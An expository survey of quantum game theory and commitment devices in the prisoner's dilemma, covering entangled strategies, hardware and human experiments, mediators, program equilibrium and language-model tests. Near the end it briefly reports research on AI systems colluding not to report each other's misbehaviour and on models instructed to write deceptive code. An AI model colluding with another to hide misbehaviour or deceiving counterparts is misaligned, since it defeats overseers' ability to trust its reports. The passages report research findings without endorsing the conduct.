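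Pappa, Kumar and colleagues (2014), in *Nonlocality and conflicting interest games*, asked whether entanglement can also help players whose interests conflict. In their game each player has a private type, 0 or 1, with all combinations equally likely, and chooses a move, 0 or 1. The payoffs, with Alice's first, are:

| Moves (Alice, Bob) | At least one player has type 0 | Both have type 1 |
|---|---|---|
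| 0, 0 | 1, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 3/4, 3/4 |

Alice prefers to meet at 0 and Bob at 1. Whenever they coordinate correctly, their payoffs add up to 3/2. Classical players can coordinate correctly at most three quarters of the time, so their average joint payoff cannot exceed 9/8, and the best fair equilibrium gives each 9/16, or 0.5625. Two other equilibria give one player 11/16 and the other 7/16, so the players disagree about which to use. With entanglement, they coordinate correctly about 85% of the time and are equally likely to meet at 0 or 1. Each averages 0.64, and this is also an equilibrium. Pappa and colleagues also played the game with pairs of photons and measured average payoffs of 0.621 and 0.625.

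*Three-player conflicting interest games and nonlocality* (Bolonek-Lasoń, 2016) describes a game with both fair and unfair classical equilibria. With quantum advice, only fair equilibria remain, and their payoffs are higher.

When competitors coordinate better, other people may lose. Dahl and Landsburg (2011), in *Quantum Strategies*, consider two airlines that each receive a private signal about demand and then set a high or a low price. If only one airline sets a low price, it earns 50 and its rival earns nothing. If both set high prices, each earns 60 when at least one signal is good and nothing when both are bad. If both set low prices, each earns 20 when at least one signal is good and 1 when both are bad. In the only classical equilibrium, both airlines always set the low price and earn an average of 15.25 each, and classical signals don't improve on this. Entangled signals raise the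 average to 33.83. Passengers lose more than the airlines gain, and Dahl and Landsburg expect that a regulator would want to prohibit the technology.

Entanglement could not help the airlines if two high prices earned 40 each instead of 60. The payoffs after a good signal would then be 50, 40, 20 and 0, making the game a prisoner's dilemma, and the low price would dominate whatever the signals were. Dahl and Landsburg exclude this case "to keep things interesting".

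### Results from 2025 and 2026

In some games, players can coordinate perfectly with entanglement but not without it. In the magic square game, Alice gets the number of a row in a three-by-three grid and Bob gets the number of a column. Each fills in three entries, all +1 or −1. Alice's must multiply to +1 and Bob's to −1, and they must agree on the square where the row and column cross. No single grid satisfies every condition, because the product of all nine entries would have to be both +1 and −1. Classical players win at most 8/9 of the time, whereas players with two entangled pairs can always win. *Zero-Error Nash Equilibrium* (2025) studies equilibria in which no such errors occur, and gives two- and three-player examples that can be reached with entanglement but not with classical advice.

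Wang, Scarpa and Winter (2026) showed in *Playing Bayesian games better with separable quantum states* that players can benefit from quantum signals even without entanglement. In one of their games, Bob sees a colour and Alice sees nothing. Both give an answer. Alice also names a colour, and Bob guesses which one she named. Both are paid for coordinating, much as in the red and green game, but if Bob guesses correctly, he earns a bonus and Alice pays a larger fine.

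Alice therefore has to keep her colour secret from Bob, which is difficult with classical advice because any signal that lets Bob answer well for both of his possible colours also reveals something about hers. A single qubit in one of four states avoids the problem. Bob chooses a measurement to suit his colour and coordinates correctly 85% of the time, but he can't learn Alice's colour from any measurement. Once the bonus and fine are large enough, the players average at most 0.75 in any classical correlated equilibrium and about 0.85 with the qubit. The qubit isn't entangled with anything, so it is easier to produce than an entangled pair, though whoever prepares it must not tell Bob which state it is in.

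None of these games has a dominant move. If defecting is better for each player under every combination of private facts, the proof for the prisoner's dilemma applies unchanged.

### Payoffs computed from correlations

Iqbal and Weigert's *Quantum Correlation Games* (2004) seems to contradict that proof. It gives the prisoner's dilemma a new equilibrium using entangled pairs that the players only measure. To answer van Enk and Pike's objection that a quantum game is a different game from the classical one, Iqbal and Weigert kept the moves and the payoff formula the same for classical and entangled pairs.

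In each of many rounds, a player measures either along a common axis, which counts as cooperating, or along an axis tilted by an angle θ, which counts as defecting. A player who picks θ must cooperate with probability p = g(θ), where g is a function announced in advance. An arbiter then calculates how strongly the results correlate when one player's axis is tilted and the other's is not. The arbiter uses this correlation to compute a probability of cooperating for each player and enters it into the ordinary payoff formula.

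Classical pairs have a correlation of −1 + 2θ/π, and the arbiter recovers exactly p. For entangled pairs it is −cos θ, and the arbiter gets a different number,

p′ = g(π(1 − cos θ)/2).

If Bob's number is q′, Alice's payoff is 1 + 4q′ − p′(1 + q′), so she does best by making p′ zero. Bob likewise does best by making q′ zero. In one of Iqbal and Weigert's examples, g falls from 1/2 to 0 between 0° and 45°, then jumps to 1/2 and climbs to 1 at 180°. With entangled pairs, p′ is zero at θ = 60°, where the true p is 5/9. At the new equilibrium, each player therefore cooperates in five rounds out of nine.

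The players gain nothing, because p′ and q′ are both zero and the arbiter therefore pays each of them 1, as for mutual defection. The same is true of every equilibrium of this kind, whatever g is.

Iqbal and Weigert also say that full cooperation can be an equilibrium for certain functions that jump at 90°, but this would require g to equal both 0 and 1 at that angle, which is impossible. In one of their two examples, g(90°) is 0, so the players defect. In the other, it is 1, but a player who tilts the axis slightly further makes p′ almost zero and earns nearly 5 against a cooperator.

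If g is continuous and gives a different probability for each angle, the equilibrium at mutual defection does not move, because p is then zero only at 0° or 180°, where the classical and quantum correlations agree. Iqbal and Weigert also point out that unentangled pairs can shift the equilibria, and that no violation of Bell's limits is needed. The new equilibria come from a payment rule that measures cooperation correctly for one kind of particle but not for another.

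### Is entanglement disguised communication?

In a dispute about a game like the red and green one, Daniel Davies argued that sharing entangled particles is cheating in a game without communication (*Raining cats and dogs*, Crooked Timber blog, 2004). Davies imagined a butler who sees one player's question and answer, walks to the other player's office, sees the question there, and says only "say yes" or "say no". The instruction reveals neither the first player's question nor the answer, yet nobody would say that the players were not communicating.

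Landsburg replied in the comments that entangled particles behave in this odd way and butlers do not, so players with the particles but no butler need their own model. That seems right. Unlike the particles, Lurch has to learn both questions before speaking, and could then arrange a win every time. The particles leave their source before anyone asks a question, and players who use them win at most about 85% of the time. Alice could not use them to send Bob even a yes or no, because of no-signalling.

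Davies has a point about definitions. If "no communication" means that the relation between the players' answers may not depend on both questions, it rules out entanglement. Game theorists can define the term that way, but then they need another name for players who cannot send messages and still win 85% of the time.

For the prisoner's dilemma, the definition makes no difference, because Alice would defect even if Lurch told her exactly what Bob had done.

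## Experiments on quantum devices and with human players

Physicists have run versions of the EWL game on atomic nuclei, photons, trapped ions and superconducting chips. The experimenters chose the moves and also did the referee's work, so these experiments test whether a device behaves as calculated. Researchers at Hewlett-Packard instead paid people to choose quantum moves and simulated the qubits on an ordinary computer.

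### Nuclear spins

In 2002, Du, Li and colleagues reported the first run of the quantum prisoner's dilemma in *Experimental realization of quantum games on a quantum computer*, using a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) machine in Hefei, China. Their qubits were the spins of two hydrogen nuclei in cytosine, one of the bases of DNA. Radio pulses rotated the spins, and the natural interaction between the nuclei produced J. Letting that interaction continue through the rest of its cycle produced J†. A round took less than 0.3 seconds, and the spins kept their quantum state for about 3 seconds.

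Du and colleagues ran the game at 19 levels of entanglement, evenly spaced from γ = 0 to π/2. At each level the pulses carried out the equilibrium moves predicted by theory: D and D at the six lowest levels, D and Q at the next two, and Q and Q at the other eleven. The payoffs were within 8% of the theoretical values. Du and colleagues blamed the errors mainly on an uneven magnetic field, imperfect pulses and drift in the measurements.

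The run confirms the calculation but hardly tests the players' incentives. Each player gets 1 from (D, D) and 3 from (Q, Q) at every γ, so the predicted payoff does not depend on the entanglement at 17 of the 19 levels. The payoffs in the published graph jump at the two thresholds because the experimenters changed the moves there. To test an equilibrium, they would also have needed rounds in which one player departs from it.

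NMR machines work on vast numbers of molecules at once and cannot put them all in the state |CC⟩, so the experimenters prepared a mixture that behaves like it. Khan, Solmeyer and colleagues see no promising way to scale the method up or connect it to a quantum communication link, which players in separate places would need. The results of a three-qubit NMR game differed from the predictions by 15 to 20%.

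### Photons

Prevedel, Stefanov and colleagues (2007), in *Experimental realization of a quantum game on a one-way quantum computer*, used four photons entangled in polarization. Measuring two of the photons carried out Alice's and Bob's moves, and the referee read the records from the other two. The four-photon state already included the entangling operations, so the referee did not have to apply J† afterwards.

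The experimenters gave each player four moves and measured all 16 combinations. Their gates differ from J, and the difference exchanges the roles of two moves. Their move d flips both records, as Q does in the EWL game, and their move q flips only the player's own, as defection does. Their cooperative equilibrium is therefore (d, d). In theory, a player facing d earns 3 by also playing d, 1 by cooperating, 0 by playing q, and 0.5 by playing a move halfway between cooperation and q. This design can show whether departing from the equilibrium lowers a player's payoff, at least for those moves.

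Prevedel and colleagues report "good agreement" and graph the payoffs but give no overall error. The four-photon state had a fidelity of 0.62 to the ideal state, where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.5 requires entanglement among all four photons. They counted only the rounds in which all four photons reached the detectors, so players with money at stake would need a rule for the other rounds.

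### Trapped ions and public quantum computers

In *Demonstration of Bayesian quantum game on an ion trap quantum computer* (2018), Solmeyer, Linke and colleagues ran a game with private information on five ions. They tested all 16 combinations of allowed strategies, so they could work out the equilibria from the measured payoffs instead of assuming them.

Researchers have also used the superconducting chips that IBM makes available over the internet. Kairon, Thapliyal and colleagues (2020) ran a three-player dilemma on them and studied how much of the quantum advantage remains when the starting qubits are faulty. A 2022 conference paper, cited in *Entanglement in the Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (2026), reported running the prisoner's dilemma itself.

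*Experimental Implementation of the Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma on NISQ Hardware* (Díaz Agreda, Andrade Hoyos and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on a related game with two to nine players. Everyone gets a benefit of 2 if at least one player volunteers, and the volunteers split a cost of 1. Every player made the same equilibrium move, a phase change that should make everyone volunteer. After correction for readout errors, everyone volunteered more than 70% of the time, even with nine players. Average payoffs exceeded the classical equilibrium payoff by about 0.17 with two players and by 0.24 to 0.28 with nine.

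However, the average payoff does not depend on how many players volunteer, as long as at least one does. The volunteers share a fixed cost, so a group of N players then averages 2 − 1/N each. Only rounds with no volunteers lower the average. With nine players, the formulas give an ideal margin of about 0.47, so noise removed 40 to 50% of it. Since every player always used the equilibrium move, the run could not test whether a player would gain by switching.

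### People choosing quantum moves

Chen and Hogg (2006), in *How Well Do People Play a Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma?*, tested the game with human subjects. Chen, Hogg and Huberman (2006) describe the sessions in *Behavior of Multi-Agent Protocols Using Quantum Entanglement*. Each of n players holds a sum W and either keeps it or contributes all of it to the group. The contributions are multiplied by a factor a and shared equally among all players. With two players and a = 1.5, each gets 1.5W if both contribute and W if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets 0.75W and the other gets 1.75W, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

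The researchers held six sessions of 6 to 16 people, who played in groups of two to four. They reshuffled the groups every period to keep reputations from forming. In all but the first session, participants played both the classical and the quantum game in one afternoon.

In the quantum game, every two players in a group shared a simulated pair of entangled qubits. Each participant entered three angles, which are enough to specify any rotation of a qubit. A server applied the moves, undid the entanglement and measured the qubits. A participant paid if any of their qubits was measured as "contribute".

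Participants got instructions, a quiz and a practice session. One software tool showed the odds of each outcome, given the player's chosen move and a guess at the opponent's move. Another showed which move would produce each outcome against the guessed move. Players could also send their group three numbers in each of two rounds before choosing.

In the mixed equilibria of the full game, players in a group of n contribute at a rate of 1 − 2^−(n−1), which is 50% for pairs, 75% for groups of three and 87.5% for groups of four. The observed rates were consistent with these figures and higher than the classical rates in every session. People also contributed in the classical game, where theory predicts that nobody will. Chen and colleagues attribute this to altruism or to a remaining effect of reputation.

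The match with theory is only weak evidence that participants played skillfully. A participant who entered random angles would make the records in each pair equally likely, which gives exactly the predicted contribution rates. Chen and Hogg found that people nearly achieved the predicted payoffs without using the mixed strategies that theory prescribes. Some participants probably learned to find good replies, since one of the tools calculated them, but the average rates cannot establish that.

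The cooperation also depended on enforcement. Chen and colleagues explain that players in effect authorize a charge to their accounts before they know the outcome. In the experiment, the server determined who paid, without using any quantum hardware. *A Practical Quantum Mechanism for the Public Goods Game*, which sets out the theory, nevertheless claims to solve the free-rider problem without a third party to enforce contributions.

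A quantum mechanism can also do worse than the ordinary one. In *Experiments with Probabilistic Quantum Auctions*, Chen and Hogg (2007) found that a conventional sealed-bid auction achieved more than 96% of the possible value, while quantum auctions with simulated qubits achieved about 33%. Many of the quantum auctions ended without a winner.

### An entanglement measure for ordinary games

Hanauske, Bernius and colleagues (2008), in *Experimental Validation of Quantum Game Theory*, treated ordinary play as if it were already a quantum game. They took cooperation rates for nine payoff tables from two earlier experiments, in which pairs of students played repeatedly and each round had a 75% chance of leading to another. They then calculated how well Q performs compared with D in the two-parameter game and averaged the result over all values of γ. This gives their main indicator of cooperation:

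N = (π³/32)[5(R − P) − (T − S)].

Averaging removes γ, so N depends only on the payoffs, and nobody measured or fitted the entanglement of any pair of players. Hanauske and colleagues compared N with classical indicators, including one that Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo had proposed for repeated games:

δ* = 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

It estimates how likely another round must be before cooperation is worth the risk, so a lower value predicts more cooperation. These are the results for the six games in the Blonski experiment:

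| T, R, P, S | Cooperation rate | N | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140, 90, 30, 0 | 37.6% | 155.0 | 0.571 |
| 120, 90, 50, 0 | 37.0% | 77.5 | 0.667 |
| 100, 90, 80, 70 | 21.4% | 19.4 | 0.667 |
| 130, 90, 70, 30 | 15.4% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 100, 90, 70, 0 | 13.4% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 100, 90, 80, 0 | 2.8% | −48.5 | 0.9 |

Hanauske and colleagues give 0.786 for δ* in the first row, which would make the classical indicator fail on the most cooperative game. That value is correct only if P is 60, but they list P as 30 and use 30 to calculate N. With the corrected value, δ* never puts two games in the wrong order, though it ties two pairs.

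The two indicators are also closely related. Substituting one formula into the other gives

N = (π³/32)(T − S)(4 − 5δ*).

N therefore combines the classical indicator with the spread between the best and worst payoffs. It separates the two games with δ* = 0.667 because their spreads are 120 and 30. A classical account in which people also respond to the size of the stakes would fit just as well. Another quantum indicator, the entanglement level at which Q starts to outperform D on average, depends on the payoffs only through (R − P)/(T − S), so it always ranks games as δ* does.

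Hanauske and colleagues say that neither the players nor their brains are entangled, and suggest that entanglement in the model may stand for empathy. But they use it to explain whatever the payoffs don't. If players cooperate more when another round is more likely, they say the higher chance has raised the players' entanglement. They explain greater cooperation among Chen and Hogg's subjects the same way, saying that the quantum rules raised those subjects' entanglement. When data from people playing against a computer program did not fit, Hanauske and colleagues replied that entanglement needs two people.

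A rival explanation, that fear of retaliation can sustain cooperation in repeated games, makes more specific predictions. Suppose an opponent uses "grim trigger", cooperating until the first defection and then defecting forever. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one half, whether the opponent is a person or a machine. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) tested this prediction by having people play robots that they knew used grim trigger, with different chances of another round.

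Retaliation can't explain cooperation in a single round, but altruism or guilt could. In Heuer and Orland's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), subjects decided how to play against ten others all at once, so nobody could respond to an earlier move.

None of these explanations needs entanglement, and a cooperation rate could not show that entanglement was present. Evidence for it would have to come from a test like the red and green game, where separated players answer varying questions and win more often than any prior agreement allows.

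### A proposal for high-frequency trading

In *Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma and High Frequency Trading on the Quantum Cloud*, Khan and Bao (2021) suggest a practical use for the quantum game in high-frequency trading, where computers place orders at great speed to profit from small price movements. In their model, two traders each choose to buy, which counts as cooperation, or sell, which counts as defection. Khan and Bao assume the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs instead of deriving them from prices.

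Khan and Bao would run the EWL game on quantum computers rented over the internet, and they expect payoffs of up to 2.5 each. In the equilibrium with those payoffs, one trader would buy and the other sell in every round, so the joint buying that the model treats as good for the market would never happen. To reach 3 each, they turn to "agreement contracts and the ability to enforce them", which would be built up through repeated play and would not need qubits.

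The exchange would have to wait for both traders' moves, apply J†, measure the qubits and place orders according to the results, even if a trader who wanted to sell ends up buying. The orders would have to be binding, because if traders could treat the result as advice, both would sell. Waiting for the slower trader would also delay trades in a business that depends on speed. On a rented quantum computer, each trader's move would arrive as ordinary instructions, so the exchange could calculate the result itself, like the classical judge Eisert and colleagues considered.

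In a follow-up, *Quantum Advantage in Trading*, Khan, Linke and colleagues (2025) ran trading games on an ion-trap computer. According to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Strategy Shows Payoff in Financial Games Played on Real Quantum Computer*, they fixed the moves of all traders but one and varied the remaining trader's move. That trader's payoff was highest at the recommended quantum move, in games with up to six traders. This directly checks the equilibrium, but only within a restricted set of moves, and the experiment did not simulate a real market.

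Entanglement may also be useful in trading. *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement* (2026) mentions a simplified trading problem among the single-round tasks in which researchers have looked for a quantum advantage. Traders in a prisoner's dilemma need a referee, unlike traders who only need to coordinate.

Two traders in a real dilemma would have a reason to join an exchange that could enforce the records, since each would get 2.5 instead of 1. But each would do even better by joining and then selling through another exchange, an option that none of these experiments gave players.

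## Commitment devices that change the prisoner's dilemma

A trader who can sell through another exchange has no reason to accept the quantum exchange's records unless something binds her to them. A *commitment device* is anything that penalizes a player for breaking a promise about a future action, or makes breaking it impossible. Examples include a contract with a penalty and an agent whose instructions the player can't withdraw. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that players can gain by restricting their own choices.

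### Why the promise has to be conditional

A signal gives a player information but does not change her moves or payoffs, so it does not commit her to anything. A binding promise does commit her, but in the prisoner's dilemma it can leave her worse off. If Alice binds herself to cooperate whatever Bob does, and Bob knows it, he defects, just as he would if he had watched her move first. She gets 0 instead of the 1 she would get without the promise.

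An unconditional commitment helps only if it changes the other player's best reply. In the Chicken game described earlier, if Alice binds herself to defect, Bob's best reply is to cooperate, which gives him 2 instead of 0 and gives Alice 8. In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to a fixed move doesn't change the other player's best reply, because defection is dominant.

Alice therefore needs a promise that depends on Bob, such as "I will cooperate if you are bound to cooperate". If both players instead promise to copy the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the promises. If one promises to copy and the other to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies them. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's, which cannot be true of both. Its commitments avoid this problem because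 each depends on the other player's commitment, not on the resulting move.

### A deposit that both players can lose

Suppose Alice and Bob each hand over a deposit d before they play. Whoever cooperates gets it back, and whoever defects loses it:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − d |
| **Alice defects** | 5 − d, 0 | 1 − d, 1 − d |

Defecting against a cooperator earns less than the 3 from cooperating once the deposit d exceeds 2, and defecting against a defector earns less than the 0 from cooperating once d exceeds 1. If d is above 2, cooperation is dominant, and both players get 3 and keep their deposits. If d is between 1 and 2, the game becomes a form of Chicken, in which each player wants to be the only defector. For other payoffs, d has to exceed both T − R and P − S to make cooperation dominant, so if T were 100 and R stayed at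 3, the deposit would have to be more than 97.

The players also have to be willing to pay the deposit. Suppose each decides separately, and a deposit of 3 binds whoever pays it even if the other pays nothing. If only Alice pays, she will cooperate and Bob will defect, so she gets 0 and he gets 5. If both pay, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. These are the payoffs of the original dilemma, with paying in place of cooperating, so neither player pays. To avoid this, the deposit must take effect only if both pay. If the holder returns a lone deposit before play begins, Alice gets 3 if both pay and 1 otherwise, so she risks nothing by paying.

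Qin (2005), in *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, studied players who choose their own penalties. Each offers to pay the other a sum for defecting against a cooperator, and the offer binds without the other's consent. With the payoffs used here, Qin's conditions allow only a penalty of 2, which means a player facing a cooperator earns the same by defecting as by cooperating. Larger penalties fail because each player would rather offer less. If Alice offers 3 and Bob only 1.5, Alice still does best to cooperate, since the 1.5 Bob would pay her for defecting is more than the 1 she would get from mutual defection. Bob then defects, pays her and keeps 3.5. If the penalty is also due when both defect, no amount works.

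The economists Jackson and Wilkie found that one-sided promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, according to *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Some later proposals therefore require the other player to accept the payments first.

Common-law courts may also limit the size of a penalty because, as Qin explains, they refuse to enforce an agreed penalty that seems to exceed the victim's loss. Here, compared with mutual cooperation, a cooperator who meets a defector loses 3 and the defector gains 2, so a penalty between 2 and 3 is both enforceable and large enough to deter defection. If T were 7, the defector would gain 4, and no enforceable penalty would be large enough. An enforceable penalty can deter defection only when 2R > T + S.

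Somebody has to hold the deposits and find out what the players did. If the players kept their own money, they could defect and then refuse to pay the penalty. Whoever receives forfeited deposits, whether the holder or the other player, has a reason to accuse honest players of defecting. If the holder misses some defections, the deposit must be larger than 2.

### Mediators who play for those who sign up

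Monderer and Tennenholtz analyzed a *mediator* who plays on behalf of any player who chooses to delegate their move. The mediator announces in advance a plan to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone.

| | Bob delegates | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice cooperates** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
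| **Alice defects** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 more if the other player also delegates. The mediator needs no deposits and doesn't have to watch anyone's moves. It only has to know who has delegated. The size of the temptation payoff T makes no difference, because nobody can get T from a player who has delegated.

Kalai and colleagues get the same table without a central mediator. In their example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer. A "flexible" lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer corresponds to delegating. The lawyers must know each other's type, and their clients must be unable to overrule them.

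Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who delegates alone gets 1, the same as by defecting. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes another kind of mediator, who promises payments that never have to be made if the players act as intended. Suppose the mediator also promises 0.1 to anyone who delegates alone. As long as the players believe this promise, delegating is strictly better than cooperating or defecting directly, so both players delegate and the mediator pays nothing.

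### Programs that read one another

Players can also cooperate without relying on a mediator's judgment. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, lets each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. If both submit the same program, which cooperates when the two texts are identical and defects otherwise, both cooperate. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a *program equilibrium*, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program. This avoids circularity because the programs compare texts and do not wait for each other's moves.

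The programs must always finish, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a language without loops. Their output must also be binding, because if Alice can read her program's answer and then defect anyway, the program doesn't commit her to anything. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out the moves.

Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, a kind of result that shows how wide a range of payoffs is possible in equilibrium. Any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing independently can arise in a program equilibrium, provided each player gets at least the payoff that the other cannot stop them from getting. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1.

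Kalai and colleagues extended this to choices that the players make jointly at random. For example, two players each choose whether to fight for a prize or give way. Both get 2 if both fight, and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Fighting is dominant, but a fair lottery over who gives way would give each player 5 on average.

The players can run this lottery without an official. Each chooses a device that specifies a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to pick the outcome. If Alice draws her number at random, the fractional part is random whatever number Bob chose, so he cannot bias the result. If the plans differ, both devices play their fallback moves, which here means fighting. Players may also choose a neutral device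 that plays the original game.

The theorem describes what is mathematically possible, but Kalai and colleagues warn that their devices may not be "natural" in real life. The devices must also be visible to each other. Kalai and colleagues cite the economists Katz and Shapiro, who argued that unobserved delegation could not really change a game's equilibrium, though later work disputes this for some stricter kinds of equilibrium.

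### Cooperation by proof

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the two defect against each other.

A program could instead run the other program to predict its move. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends. A program that always defects gets 1 + 4ε on average against this program. With the payoffs used here, cooperating with it is the best reply as long as ε is at most 1/3.

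*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that searches for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it does not. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

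Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Let F be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If the system can prove F, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so F is true. The system can prove this conditional from FairBot's code. The logician Martin Löb proved that whenever a system of this kind can prove "if F is provable, then F is true", it can also prove F. A proof of F therefore exists, both FairBots find it, and they cooperate. The argument still works if the two programs are written in different languages.

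FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 5. PrudentBot, from the same paper, avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

These results assume programs that can search through proofs without limit. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that check only proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies of such a program still cooperate if the limit is large enough. They built the theory in Lean, a proof-checking language.

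They also studied programs that get only partial information about each other. With no information, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, which they see as a danger in some settings. Some safety methods rely on one AI system to report another's misbehavior, and two systems that can read each other may agree not to report it.

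### Bargaining, threats and bluffs

Once the players can commit, many agreements are possible. Suppose Alice's program tosses a coin between C and D if Bob's program always cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If Bob cooperates, he averages 1.5 and Alice averages 4. If he refuses, he gets 1, so cooperating is his best reply, and the pair is a program equilibrium. Bob could make the same demand of Alice. If both do, neither condition is met and each gets 1.

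The players therefore face a bargaining problem like the one in Chicken, where the advantage goes to whoever first makes a convincing demand. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a deal takes effect only if both parties sign the same one. Non-binding talk cannot stop anyone from defecting, but it can help the players pick the same contract.

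Bluffing becomes a problem when players have private information. Bob may claim that mutual defection is worth 2 to him instead of 1, and that he would therefore refuse 1.5. If Alice believes him, she has to ask for less. If she treats a true claim as a bluff, both end up defecting. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies devices that disclose private facts only under stated conditions. It gives examples where a fully efficient outcome is possible with these devices but not with unconditional disclosure.

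### Tests with language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read strategic programs. They took 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

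An error rate of 12% would be low enough for conditional cooperation in a single round. If a program misreads its opponent with probability e, a cooperator averages 3(1 − e) against it and a defector averages 1 + 4e. Cooperating gives the higher average as long as e is below 2/7, or about 29%. But a player who wanted to cheat would search for code that the program misreads, and the benchmark did not test for that.

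Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, with instructions to maximize payoffs, to do so without deception, or to deceive where useful. Each program played ten rounds and could read its opponent's code. Between matches, each model saw its opponent's last program and rewrote its own. The deceptive models tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to write misleading code with any frequency, but did not clearly outperform them.

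The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less later, as the models settled on simple strategies similar to tit-for-tat. Reciprocity can sustain cooperation over repeated rounds even if programs don't read each other's code, so this experiment provides little evidence about commitment in a single round.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs instead of relying on formal proofs.

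Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of producing cooperation among six models in four dilemmas. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and then voted on them. The contracts set payments between the players that depended on their moves. These are the average payoffs, on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
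|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation among changing partners | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

Without any arrangement, all the models except the older GPT-4o consistently defected. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifts toward the better-earning models, mediators and contracts both produced almost full cooperation. The software carried out every contract and mediator's plan exactly, so the experiment shows that models can write and accept useful commitments when enforcement is automatic. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models also negotiated their own contracts, but they did poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions.

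### The EWL referee as an enforcer

The next table compares the EWL referee with these devices when one player complies (by playing Q, delegating or cooperating) and the other defects. The EWL game has maximal entanglement and the moves C, D and Q. In the deposit scheme, both players have paid a deposit of 3.

| | EWL referee | Mediator | Deposit holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | The referee, by applying J† and paying from the records | The mediator, by moving for those who delegate | The holder, by keeping the deposit |
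| What the enforcer observes | The two final records | Who has delegated | Both players' moves |
| Defector's payoff, instead of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Complying player's payoff | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Temptations it can withstand | Any T | Any T | T below 6 |
| Can a player stay out? | No | Yes | Yes, before paying in |

The EWL referee imposes the heaviest loss, equivalent to fining a lone defector 5 and paying it to the other player. This fine is a fairly natural classical interpretation of the equilibrium at (Q, Q), although Landsburg writes that equilibria in games where players communicate by quantum means seem to have no natural classical interpretation.

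The referee's power over unwilling players is more unusual. Kalai and colleagues call a set of commitment devices *voluntary* if each player can still make any ordinary move, whatever device the other player chooses. Mediators and two-sided deposits meet this condition. The EWL game does not, because Alice's Q flips Bob's record whatever he plays. If the players could refuse the referee, both would have reason to accept, since each would get 3 instead of 1. But they would have the same reason to accept a mediator, and a mediator does not need qubits.

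### What the word "entanglement" adds in a fishery

Firms with open access to a fish stock tend to overfish it, which Mamada and Perrings (2022) treat as a prisoner's dilemma in *"Entanglement" and the Exploitation of Common Pool Resources*. Borrowing a quantum term, they argue that the institutions communities use to manage such resources "entangle" the users' strategies. They show that, for two firms sharing a fishery, there is an entanglement mechanism that assures the cooperative outcome.

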